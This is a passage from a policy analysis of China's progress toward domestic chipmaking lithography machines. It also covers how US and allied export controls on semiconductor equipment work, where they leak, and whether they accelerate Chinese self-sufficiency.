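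Even 20 machines could matter if they worked well. Suppose each prints 150 wafers per hour and runs 70% of the time, and an advanced wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. Twenty machines could then support about 38,000 wafers a month, more than Nikkei's sources thought all of China was producing in early 2026. At 50 wafers per hour and 50% running time, they could support only 9,000. JP Morgan's analysts similarly wrote that volume production depends on yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

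ASML built its first immersion prototype in 2003, and chipmakers were using immersion in volume production by about 2007. ASML already had excellent non-immersion machines to build on. If Yuliangsheng's machine took equally long from its first factory tests, it would be ready for volume production around 2029. SMIC wants to start using domestic immersion machines in production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's largest foundry testing first domestic immersion DUV lithography tool*.

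Foreign parts may be a bigger obstacle than the design. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that supplier delays limited Aishengna to about five machines in 2026. Yuliangsheng's machines reportedly use Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The Financial Times' sources suggested such lenses could come from the second-hand market, which would be a poor source for hundreds of machines.

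Huawei is trying to close these gaps by investing in suppliers. Its venture arm backs Zhiqi Photonics, which is working on lenses, and RSLaser, which has supplied lasers for SMEE's older machines. Lin, the Bernstein analyst, told the Financial Times that Huawei acts as a project manager, getting suppliers to work together and persuading factories to test the suppliers' machines.

In November, SMEE claimed that Chinese suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines and that they are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). If the rest includes lenses or lasers, SMEE still cannot build the machines without foreign help. The company also has a history of announcing machines early. It presented a 28 nm immersion machine in 2023, and in March 2026 said customers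 were still validating it.

### The EUV prototype

EUV is harder because air and glass absorb light at 13.5 nm, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors each absorb about 30% of the light that hits them, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. The source therefore has to be extremely bright.

ASML makes the light by hitting tens of thousands of tin droplets per second with a powerful laser, which turns them into plasma. Its production sources deliver around 600 watts. An electric discharge can also create the plasma, which is cheaper but produces less power, as All About Industries' *If ASML is not allowed to deliver to China* explains. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by combining a discharge with a laser.

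In October 2026, the startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt laser-driven EUV light source and said that 90% of its parts were Chinese (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W, exposing the gap*). If 600 watts were enough for 200 wafers per hour, 15 watts would be enough for five.

The most advanced known project is in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in early 2025, partly with components from old ASML machines. It produces EUV light, but as of August 2026 there was no report that it had printed a wafer. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, ASML's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the subject, said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology.

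ASML delivered two demonstration EUV machines to research centres in 2006, and they could print test patterns. Pre-production machines followed in 2010, with light sources that at first produced only about 10 watts. ASML demonstrated 250 watts in 2017, and EUV reached large-scale chip production around 2019, about 13 years after the demonstration machines were delivered. The Shenzhen prototype does not seem to have printed test patterns yet.

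### Funds, quotas and stockpiles

The Chinese government has wanted its own lithography machines since at least 2015, when a roadmap called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The immersion machines missed the 2025 deadline.

CSIS puts public funding for China's chip industry since 2014 at about $150 billion. Much of the equipment money has come through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Its third phase has $47.5 billion and is shifting towards lithography and chip design software. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Even so, in March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura, YMTC and the software company Empyrean called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation.

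The government also creates demand, reportedly by requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese makers. The rule is unofficial, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*, which reports that YMTC's third factory in Wuhan already meets it. For older processes, the government reportedly wants a domestic share of 70% by 2027. Quotas help new suppliers because a machine improves fastest when factories use it daily and report problems.

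Bernstein's forecasts suggest that the 50% rule has exceptions or that officials count something other than money. Lin and colleagues expect these sales, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Chinese makers | Imports | Total | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11 | 39 | 50 | 21% |
| 2026 | 15 | 43 | 58 | 26% |
| 2027 | 22 | 44 | 67 | 34% |
| 2028 | 33 | 44 | 77 | 43% |

In this forecast, the domestic share doubles even though China imports slightly more than before, because Chinese makers get most of the market's growth.

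Some of the imported machines go into storage. Chinese companies spent about $180 billion on chipmaking equipment from 2021 to 2025, mostly on imports, and bought early because they expected tighter controls. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch equipment maker, said Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. CSIS took this as evidence that many machines had not yet been installed. Bernstein also allows for further stockpiling in its import forecast. Nobody has published a reliable count of the unused machines, so it is hard to say how long Chinese factories could keep expanding after a complete ban on sales.

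### When China could do without foreign machines

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, via Reuters | December 2025 | working chips from the EUV prototype by 2028 |
| People close to the EUV project | December 2025 | 2030 is more realistic |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | no Chinese EUV machines before 2030 |
| Yole Group | 2026 | 39% of equipment domestic by 2030 |
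| Langdao Silex | October 2026 | commercial EUV light source in 2029–2031 |
| Experts interviewed in South Korea | October 2026 | a viable EUV machine unlikely before about 2036 |

The South Korean view comes from *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). This view is compatible with the Chinese government's target because a laboratory can make a few working chips long before a factory can make millions at a reasonable cost.

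Forecasters also disagree about how closely China will follow ASML's path. China's engineers know that EUV works, some of them helped build it at ASML, and they have old machines to study, which should save years of research. But ASML could rely on Zeiss, Cymer and many other specialized suppliers, while China has to develop most of its own. Salvaged parts can help complete a prototype but don't help much with building dozens of machines.

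Some of the optimism also benefits the people who express it. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that Chinese announcements may be meant to convince Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-funded projects have to show results and attract more money. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei would start mass production with EUV in 2026, but no primary source confirmed it.

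For 7 nm chips, China could use its own immersion machines instead of EUV, and SMIC's trials make that plausible around the end of the decade. But a factory without foreign equipment would also need Chinese machines for atomic layer deposition, ion implantation and high-end inspection, and a single missing machine can stop the whole line. Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025) identifies advanced materials as another obstacle. Bernstein recommends shares in the Chinese equipment makers Naura, AMEC and Piotech, but still expects China to import $44 billion of equipment in 2028.

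## Export controls on chipmaking and where they leak

Much of the $44 billion of equipment that Bernstein expects China to import in 2028 would be legal to sell under the present rules. The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence": strict limits on a few technologies and normal trade in the rest, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). This approach is hard to apply to chipmaking machines because many can make both permitted older chips and restricted advanced ones.

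### The sequence of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American export controls. One of its main tools is the Entity List, which names organisations that suppliers may not sell controlled goods to without a licence. Two of the most detailed accounts of how the controls have worked are Fuller (2023), by a political economist at Copenhagen Business School, and *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan committee that wants much tighter controls.

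| Date | Change | Scope or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands does not renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China | All EUV machines, all of China |
| 2019–2020 | The US puts Huawei on the Entity List, then tightens the rules on foreign-made chips for Huawei | Chips made with American technology |
| December 2020 | SMIC joins the Entity List | BIS presumes refusal only for equipment "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below |
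| October 2022 | Rules for advanced factories anywhere in China | Logic at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, flash memory with 128 or more layers |
| October 2023 | Tighter rules for DUV machines | Machines that align layers to within 2.4 nm |
| December 2024 | New controls on 24 types of machine, 3 types of software and HBM; 140 more organisations listed | New foreign direct product rule for equipment, with 33 countries exempt |
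| January 2025 | Foundries have to check their customers | BIS presumes that advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips |
| September 2025 | The Entity List extends to affiliates, a change that Washington later suspended | Firms at least 50% owned by a listed firm |
| November 2026 | Fewer exceptions to the foundry rule | Depends on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based |

### Banning a type of machine

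The block on EUV machines is the simplest and most successful of these controls. It covers all of China, only one company makes the machines, and it began before any Chinese chipmaker was using them in production, so China had no installed machines to keep running.

The United States has since banned more than three dozen other types of machine, all useful only for advanced chips, from sale anywhere in China. Most equipment is harder to classify. The House committee calls machines that work for both old and new processes "node-agnostic", and suppliers can still sell them to any Chinese factory that isn't specifically restricted.

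According to Fuller, the technical specification that BIS published in October 2022 to control immersion DUV machines fitted no existing machine. The Dutch government then based its rule on overlay, which is how closely a machine can align two layers that it prints itself, and set the limit at 1.5 nm. BIS adopted that limit in October 2023 and added a licence requirement for machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm. Overlay is a sensible measure because multipatterning depends on it.

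The stricter limit covers the NXT:1980i, an older ASML model that can make 7 nm chips, but only for sales to advanced factories. The ban on ASML's better models covers all of China. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for the better 2050i and 2100i fell to zero, while orders for the 1980i nearly tripled.

ASML's 1980i lithography machine can make car chips by printing most layers once, or 7 nm AI chips by printing some layers in several passes (multipatterning). The seller cannot tell from the order which the buyer will make. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, proposes restricting every machine with the aperture and overlay needed for 7 nm chips, whatever the buyer's stated purpose. That would close the gap, but it would also stop Chinese factories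 from buying the 1980i to make 28 nm chips, which the present rules allow.

### Banning a use or a buyer

The October 2022 rules were meant to separate the two uses according to what each factory makes. An American supplier needs a licence to sell anything to a Chinese factory that makes chips beyond the thresholds. "US persons" (American citizens, residents and companies) also need a licence to support such a factory, including by repairing machines already there. These rules can have an effect within months. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, SMIC warned in February 2023 that trouble getting key equipment could delay mass production at a new $7.6 billion plant by one or two quarters.

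In 2021, Khan considered the risk of diversion low because the machines are hard to move and there was no known case of a Chinese company diverting one to a forbidden factory. But SMIC ordered equipment in the name of its many older factories, and according to Fuller, that equipment could only plausibly have been for its advanced factory in Shanghai. Outside vendors, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought spare parts for the same factory. One vendor was right beside SMIC's plant in Beijing.

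The October 2023 revision created more gaps in the controls. It exempted third-country companies operating in China from the rule on US persons and still let research factories buy equipment. BIS also changed some controls to cover machines "designed for" advanced production rather than machines "capable of" it, to match Japan's wording, so a supplier could in theory get a licence for a machine that works at 7 nm but was designed for an older process.

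The Entity List restricts sales to named buyers, so regulators don't have to determine how the equipment will be used. It clearly affects the firms on it, as the three big American equipment makers cut their sales to restricted Chinese firms by 56% from 2022 to 2024. But a listing only works against companies that regulators have identified, and an executive at an equipment maker told CSIS that some Chinese customers changed their names from one quarter to the next.

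Lam Research's sales suggest how unlisted Chinese firms may replace restricted ones as buyers. From 2023 to 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese firms that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the firms that would be restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that newer companies had replaced the listed ones. Among them were SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which it considers part of a network of factories working for Huawei. The United States listed both in December 2024, after they had been buying for years. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, and the committee did not accuse Lam or any other equipment maker of breaking the law.

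Some important firms are still not on the list. CXMT had not been added by late 2025, although the rules for advanced factories do apply to it. Patel and colleagues noted that the controls did not cover all of Huawei's new factories.

Suppliers can also get licences to sell to listed companies. Two equipment makers gave the committee records of 262 applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates from 2021 to 2024. BIS approved 149 of them and refused 27; the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The approved machines were probably for older processes, but the same machine can also serve advanced ones. BIS treated the flash memory maker YMTC much more strictly, which suggests that it chose to be lenient with SMIC and that the list itself was not at fault.

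Enforcement has recently become more visible. In February 2026, Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252 million, the second-largest penalty in BIS's history, according to the research firm Kharon. Almost every case Kharon reviewed involved shipments to SMIC. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in November 2025 complained that BIS was short of staff, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025).

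### What China bought between the rules

The allies imposed export controls later than the United States, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. Orders surged in the third quarter of 2023, partly because Dutch and Japanese rules were about to take effect. American suppliers also sold more, which Fuller attributes to generous licensing.

The House committee obtained sales data from the five largest equipment makers. China spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and provided 39% of their revenue. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the Chinese total. The growth in lithography was especially fast:

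| China's share of ASML's sales, by number of machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| DUV without immersion | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Most of this trade was with unrestricted customers. In 2024, the five companies sold about $5 billion of equipment to Chinese firms that were restricted at the time: $2.98 billion from ASML, $1.23 billion from Tokyo Electron and $0.79 billion from the three American companies together. The committee defines "restricted" broadly, including firms that are only on American lists of military companies or on a list that limits investment. Its case rests more on a measure that also counts firms restricted after the sales. For four of the five equipment makers, 45% of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 came from firms that the United States had restricted by February 2025.

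AEI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, for $5–7 billion, and that these could support several million 7 nm wafers. The wafer estimate assumes the machines run almost nonstop and make nothing else. At a more cautious 1,900 advanced wafers a month per machine, the rate used in the favourable case for China's own machines, 90 machines could print about 170,000 wafers a month. That is still nearly three times the highest estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026.

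The number of lithography machines therefore cannot be holding SMIC back now. The House committee itself reports that China's advanced logic capacity has grown only a little since 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the estimates by Patel and colleagues but fits Nikkei's lower ones. If the committee is right, something else must be limiting growth, such as US export controls on other machines, low yields, or the use of most immersion machines for memory and older chips.

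### Reaching machines made abroad

American law covers a machine that Lam ships from California, and the United States has two ways to extend that law to a machine from another country.

One way the United States extends its export controls to foreign chipmaking tools is by counting their American parts. Normally a foreign product sold to China falls under American controls if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. In October 2023, BIS lowered this threshold to zero for certain lithography machines. ASML's machines contain a good deal of American content, including light sources from Cymer in California.

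The foreign direct product rule is based on technology instead of parts. A foreign company may need an American licence to sell a product if the product was made using certain American technology or software, or contains a chip made that way. The House committee argues that BIS could apply this rule to any chipmaking machine in the world, because all of them contain chips made with American technology.

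In December 2024, BIS created a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. It affects factories in countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, including American-owned ones. Suppliers there can no longer avoid the controls by shipping from outside the United States. The rule takes effect as quickly as any other sales ban, but it exempts 33 countries, including the two most important foreign suppliers, Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own, narrower rules.

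### Components, memory and design software

Controls on components are meant to keep China from building substitutes for the chipmaking machines it cannot buy. The October 2022 rules required licences for items used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, according to Converge Digest's *Summary of new US multilateral controls*. Many commercial links remained. In *How Washington Can Save its Semiconductor Controls on China*, Noon (2024) urged Washington to put Chinese equipment makers on the Entity List, forbid Americans to work with them and cut off American investment. The December 2024 listings carried out part of this proposal. TechNode's *US adds 140 Chinese semiconductor firms to Entity List* (2024) reported that Naura, Piotech, ACM Research and Skyverse were among the companies that lost access to American components.

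These controls take years to show their full effect. A Chinese equipment maker can use up its stock, redesign the machine, or buy from Japan or Germany. Components are also much easier to hide than machines, and CSIS describes smugglers who labelled precision parts as scrap to get them past customs. AEI acknowledges that China could try to import a restricted machine in pieces, but expects assembly to be slow and difficult. AEI would address complete machines first and components later.

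The December 2024 ban on HBM affected AI chips more directly, but by then Chinese firms had built up a stockpile that Huawei was still using in 2026.

Design software matters to factories as well as to chip designers. Foundries work with the software's suppliers to adapt it to each new process, so Khan listed a ban on this cooperation among the ways to slow factory construction. Khan treated cutting off designers as a fallback in case controls on factories failed. Denying designers the software would affect new designs first, because chips already in production need no further design work. It would also be hard to enforce because, as CSIS points out, software can cross a border undetected. In May 2025, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of chip design software to China, but it lifted the requirement in July.

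The December 2024 rules also cover factory software. Makers of lithography machines can use software to limit what the machines do. BIS restricted programs that would remove such limits and make DUV machines more useful for multipatterning. AEI calls the restriction a meaningful obstacle but reports that Chinese engineers have continued to write their own tools.

### Nearly three million dies from TSMC

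The largest known leak in logic dies involved dies made by TSMC rather than chipmaking machines. Since 2020, American rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, was not under the same restriction and ordered a die from TSMC. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC stopped the shipments to Sophgo and told the authorities.

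Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies of this design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei (South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*). Government officials told CSIS the number was more than 2 million (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). Huawei said it had received no chips from TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect, and Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, direct or indirect (PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered*). TSMC dies were later found in several samples of the Ascend 910C, so Huawei's denial is hard to believe unless it refers only to direct orders.

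Three million dies are a lot compared with what China could make. If Epoch AI's production estimates are right, Huawei needs just under 3 million dies for all the Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs it makes through the end of 2026, including dies lost in failed packages. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied almost the entire series, although SMIC also made some. At 19 working dies per wafer, SMIC would need about 160,000 wafers to make 3 million dies of this size, which is at least eight months of China's total advanced output as Nikkei's sources described it in early 2026.

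On 11 November 2024, the United States ordered TSMC to stop sending China advanced chips of this kind. The order immediately ended the supply of new dies, but two years later Huawei was still building chips from its stock of dies already in China.

The January 2025 rule is meant to prevent a repeat. Until then, a foundry could mostly rely on what its customer told it about a chip. It must now presume that any logic die made at 16/14 nm or below is for a restricted AI chip, unless BIS trusts the designer or another company in the supply chain can show otherwise. For example, a trusted packaging company can confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a leading AI chip.

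In 2026, a member of Congress was still calling on the government to enforce this rule (Tom's Hardware, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*). In November, BIS reduced the number of ways that designers based in restricted countries, or owned by companies there, can overcome the presumption (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS's stated aim is to oversee companies that use advanced production in third countries (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The rule still depends on the foundry finding out who really owns its customer, so a front company with a plausible product and a hidden owner could get through, though it would now have to deceive more people.

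### The options that CSET set out in 2021

Many of these problems were foreseeable. In the 2021 proposal for Georgetown's CSET, Khan compared three ways to restrict chipmaking machines:

| Option | Machines | Governments needed | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography only | EUV and immersion DUV | Netherlands and Japan, with the US | Few products to control, and a factory without them has little use for the rest | Fails if the Dutch refuse; China could concentrate its subsidies on lithography |
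| Other chokepoints | Atomic layer etching, advanced ion implantation, measurement and inspection | US and Japan, with others for some machines | Works without the Dutch | China is closer to making these machines, and many are not specific to one process node |
| All of these | Both groups | All of the above | China has to replace everything at once, and the US shares the cost with its allies | The most complex to agree on and enforce |

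Khan's comparison of thresholds shows why governments preferred a narrow ban. A ban on equipment for 16 nm and below would have affected a projected $1.1 billion of Chinese purchases in 2021, compared with $7.5 billion for a ban at 28 nm and below. But the wider ban would also have hurt China more. Khan estimated that chips just outside a 16 nm limit cost about five times as much as 5 nm chips for the same computing work, while chips just outside a 28 nm limit cost 13 times as much.

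The United States chose roughly the 16 nm threshold and now controls many classes of machine, as in Khan's broadest option. It did not adopt the country-wide limit on all immersion DUV machines that Khan had recommended along with the EUV ban. Without that limit, China was able to buy most of its 1980i machines.

### How soon a country-wide ban would matter

AEI and the House committee both want to close the gap with a ban covering all of China. The MATCH Act, which was still a bill in early December 2026, would impose such a ban on immersion machines.

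Such a ban would do little to reduce China's output of advanced chips in its first years. The pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026) estimates in *Lithography War* that about 350 immersion machines are running in China, some of them probably in foreign companies' factories. At a cautious rate of 1,900 wafers per machine per month, SMIC would need only about 32 machines to print 60,000 advanced wafers a month. Not all of the 350 are accurate enough for the tightest layers, but China could expand advanced production for a long time by moving machines over from older chips or using those still in storage. At first, the ban would mostly hurt new factories for 28 nm chips and memory.

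The ban would matter more as those machines wore out and China needed more exposures for each wafer. How long it could remain effective depends on when China's own machines are ready. SMIC hopes to use them in production in 2027, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doesn't expect them to reach commercial scale until the mid-2030s, according to Slashdot.

A broader ban might limit expansion sooner. The House committee would extend the ban to every machine that can process 300 mm wafers, as well as important components and consumables. Ion implantation and inspection machines look like the most promising targets, because every new production line needs them and China still imports most of them.

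Controls on materials would have the quickest effect. Khan compares photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used in lithography, to printer ink because a factory needs a constant supply and production falls once its stock runs out.

### Ending service and spare parts

A ban on servicing is the main way to reduce the output of machines that China already has. Since 2022, American engineers have needed a licence to service advanced Chinese factories. In April 2024, Washington was pressing the Netherlands to stop Dutch companies from servicing them too (Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines*, 2024). ASML's chief executive at the time said the company could still service everything it had sold in China, but could not use American parts for a limited number of machines (Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools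 will not hurt*). ASML earns money from this work and has a repair centre in Beijing.

Estimates of how fast the machines would decline without servicing differ widely. AEI reports that DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. Khan thought the machines could take years to fall into disrepair, and called the effect speculative. Fuller expected that strict licensing and the loss of servicing would eventually push SMIC back from 7 nm to 14 nm.

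These views are compatible, because a machine loses accuracy long before it stops. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* predicts that a loss of support would reduce yield and running time, and large AI dies are especially sensitive to defects. If poorer maintenance doubled the number of defects, the yield of a phone processor would fall from 70% to 50%. In that case, a wafer of Ascend 950 dies would provide about 23 working dies instead of 62, so SMIC could lose more than half its AI chip output even if every machine kept running.

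Chinese factories would try to limit the damage by stockpiling parts, hiring independent repair firms or taking parts from less important machines. They have perhaps 350 machines, and their advanced work needs only 32, so they could take parts from many of the others. Production of older chips would then fall first. Some factories already use outside parts and expertise to upgrade old ASML machines, and Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes this trade as harder to stop than sales of new machines. How well these measures worked would depend mostly on parts that only ASML or its suppliers can make, and there is no public count of how many China has stockpiled.

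@lithos_graphein argues that ending ASML's service in China would be a serious mistake. If ASML left, the Chinese lithography company Aishengna could take over maintenance of a fleet worth more than $25 billion, copy the machines part by part, and collect operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs and that even the factories cannot see. It is unclear how much of this data Aishengna could get without ASML's software. Chinese companies can already take apart the machines they own, but a working 1980i earns money every hour, and ASML's support is a good reason not to open it up. A factory whose machine had failed and that could not expect ASML to repair it would lose little by handing it to Aishengna's engineers.

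## Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

The warning about handing ASML's machines to Aishengna is one case of a broader argument, that export controls help the Chinese industry they are meant to slow. The argument runs as follows:

1. Chinese factories that fear losing their foreign suppliers start buying Chinese machines, even inferior ones.
2. The Chinese makers earn more money and learn from daily use in real factories.
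3. Foreign makers lose Chinese sales and have less to spend on research.
4. China ends up with better machines than it would have had without the controls.

The conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because controls also take away machines, parts and expertise that Chinese companies would have used.

### Beijing's aims and the factories' choices

The Chinese government wanted its own chipmaking machines long before the United States restricted them. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and the 2014 policy added far more money. In 2015, the roadmap for Made in China 2025, a national industrial programme, set targets for Chinese makers to supply half of the machines for 90–32 nm processes by 2020 and 30% of those for 20–14 nm by 2025.

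In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen concludes from this history that no change in American policy would persuade Beijing to give up on self-sufficiency. He compares chipmaking machines to nuclear submarines, which he says China would buy and copy if the United States offered them, while still funding its own shipyards.

The comparison overlooks that a navy buys what its government wants, while Chinese chip factories had a choice and mostly chose foreign machines. Before the controls, Chinese machine makers had only 10–15% of their home market despite years of subsidies, according to a 2026 CSIS article by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) argues that without the controls, the factories would have stayed reluctant to rely on inferior Chinese machines. The disagreement is therefore mainly about why the factories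 became more willing to buy Chinese machines.

Two cases before 2022 had a large effect on China's push for self-sufficiency. In April 2018, the United States restricted sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. The chairman of Tencent, one of China's largest technology firms, said the case showed that even very advanced mobile payments were of little use without chips and operating systems. Beijing told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip industry. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the company lost Google's services and wrote its own operating system.

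Huawei's founder claims to lead a network of more than 2,000 companies that will make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the target might be achievable for packaging and older components but is not credible for advanced logic chips.

The flash memory maker YMTC reacted to these cases before any significant American controls applied to it. In 2019, more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers began working full time on replacing American technology. This supports the critics, since American actions against other companies changed how a leading Chinese factory bought its machines. But it also means fear of controls was enough to cause the change, and lifting the controls now would probably not remove that fear. Allen suggests that by 2022, Chinese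 interest in domestic equipment was already close to its maximum, so later controls added little motive while making foreign help much harder to get.

If that is right, the worst policy is to threaten controls and then apply them slowly or loosely. This gives Chinese factories the full motive to switch to domestic machines and time to stockpile foreign ones. Fuller's account of generous American licensing supports this conclusion.

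China would benefit if US officials believed its state media's claims that sanctions have failed. China's 2015 roadmap shows that sanctions did not start the self-sufficiency policy, though they may well have made factories follow it.

### What Chinese machine makers learn

American Affairs calls CXMT a key incubator for Chinese equipment makers. CXMT has had no access to American machines since January 2025, so Chinese makers can improve theirs there. The article predicts that by 2028, every new Chinese factory will be able to run with half of its machines made in China, even without government support. It quotes an industry insider who calls the switch to Chinese machines the "largest unforced technology transfer in history".

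But Chinese companies also learned a great deal from foreign suppliers. Before October 2022, these suppliers could help advanced Chinese factories with planning, installation, repairs and troubleshooting. Industry sources told Allen that suppliers sometimes developed advanced processes for Chinese customers under contract. The controls largely stopped this help for advanced chips. Patent data also suggest that less American knowledge reaches China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12–40% in restricted fields compared with unrestricted ones.

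Open trade can build up Chinese competitors too. The United States applied no controls to the machines that make silicon solar cells, and China now dominates their production. Tesla gets more than 95% of the parts for its Shanghai factory locally, and its Chinese suppliers now also sell to its rivals. But solar cells and cars are much easier to make than advanced chips, so these cases don't show that China would have caught up equally fast in lithography.

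A comparison of chipmaking machines gives no simple pattern either:

| Class of machine | Controls | Chinese progress |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Banned for all of China since 2019 | Laboratory prototype |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Better models banned, the 1980i restricted only for advanced factories | Factory trials |
| Etching and deposition | Many advanced types restricted | Roughly 30% of the Chinese market, mostly for older processes |
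| Polishing | Looser, at least for hybrid bonding | Over 30% of the Chinese market |
| Conventional bonding and packaging | Mostly uncontrolled | World market share lower than in 2019 |

China is furthest behind in lithography, the most tightly controlled class of machines, but governments chose to control it partly because China could not make the machines. The difficulty of making them could explain both the controls and China's slow progress. Allen likewise concludes that a technology's complexity predicts China's progress better than the controls do.

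Comparing growth before and after the controls would be more informative. Shivakumar and colleagues cite a rise in the Chinese makers' share of their home market from 10–15% before the controls to 35% in 2025. But the 35% matches the industry association's high estimate, while Bernstein's figures show a solid but much smaller rise, from about 15% in the early 2020s to 21%.

Shivakumar and colleagues also write that the 35% exceeds the Made in China 2025 target of 30%. But the 2015 roadmap set that target for 20–14 nm equipment, while the 35% covers all equipment and probably consists mostly of machines for older chips.

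Research spending at China's eight largest listed equipment makers has grown very quickly since 2015. According to Allen, the growth slowed somewhat after 2021, which is hard to explain if the 2022 controls set off a boom. However, Chinese factories were spending heavily on foreign machines before the rules tightened, which may have temporarily reduced their orders from Chinese makers and slowed this growth.

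### Foreign sales and research budgets

Foreign equipment makers have not yet suffered the predicted loss of sales. According to the House committee's figures, the five largest makers' sales to China rose by two-thirds from 2022 to 2024. Allen found that the combined sales of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. Sales by ASML and the leading Japanese makers also grew faster in China.

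Some of these sales came early because customers were stockpiling, so sales could fall later. They might also have been higher without the controls. Companies told CSIS that Chinese customers were replacing American machines and that sales were growing much more slowly than they otherwise would. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* warns that this will divert revenue, and therefore research money, to Chinese and other foreign competitors.

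American companies made the same argument before the 2022 rules. In 2018, Lam told the Commerce Department that foreign companies already offered alternatives to all of its technologies, according to *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*. Lam had an interest in saying so. Its revenue in China grew in 2025 while Tokyo Electron's fell, the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese factories could easily switch to Japanese machines. But one year is weak evidence, and the companies' revenues may have diverged largely because they sell different products.

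ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in July 2024 that the company bases its forecasts on the number of wafers the world needs, regardless of which country produces them. By this reasoning, if China cannot build a factory for advanced chips, another country will build it and buy the machines. Dassen had an incentive to reassure investors, but the reasoning is sound for chips in demand worldwide. It is weaker for China's subsidized factories for older chips, which other countries might not build.

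Research budgets have also grown. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, compared 30 large chip and equipment companies over the two years before and after October 2022. Average research spending rose 68% at the companies that the controls affected and 27% at the others. After the Huawei listing in 2019, both groups had raised their spending by about 30%.

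The controls did not cause the 68% increase. Schumacher thinks it most likely happened because the affected companies sell to AI data centres, a market that was booming. Research budgets did not collapse, but the comparison cannot establish how large they would have been if sales to China had been unrestricted.

Forecasts of losses depend heavily on the scenario they assume. In October 2025, Applied Materials expected wider American controls to cost it about $600 million of revenue in its next fiscal year, according to DQIndia's *China turns U.S. sanctions into an equipment boom*. The forecast assumed that the Entity List would cover majority-owned affiliates of listed companies, under a rule that Washington later suspended.

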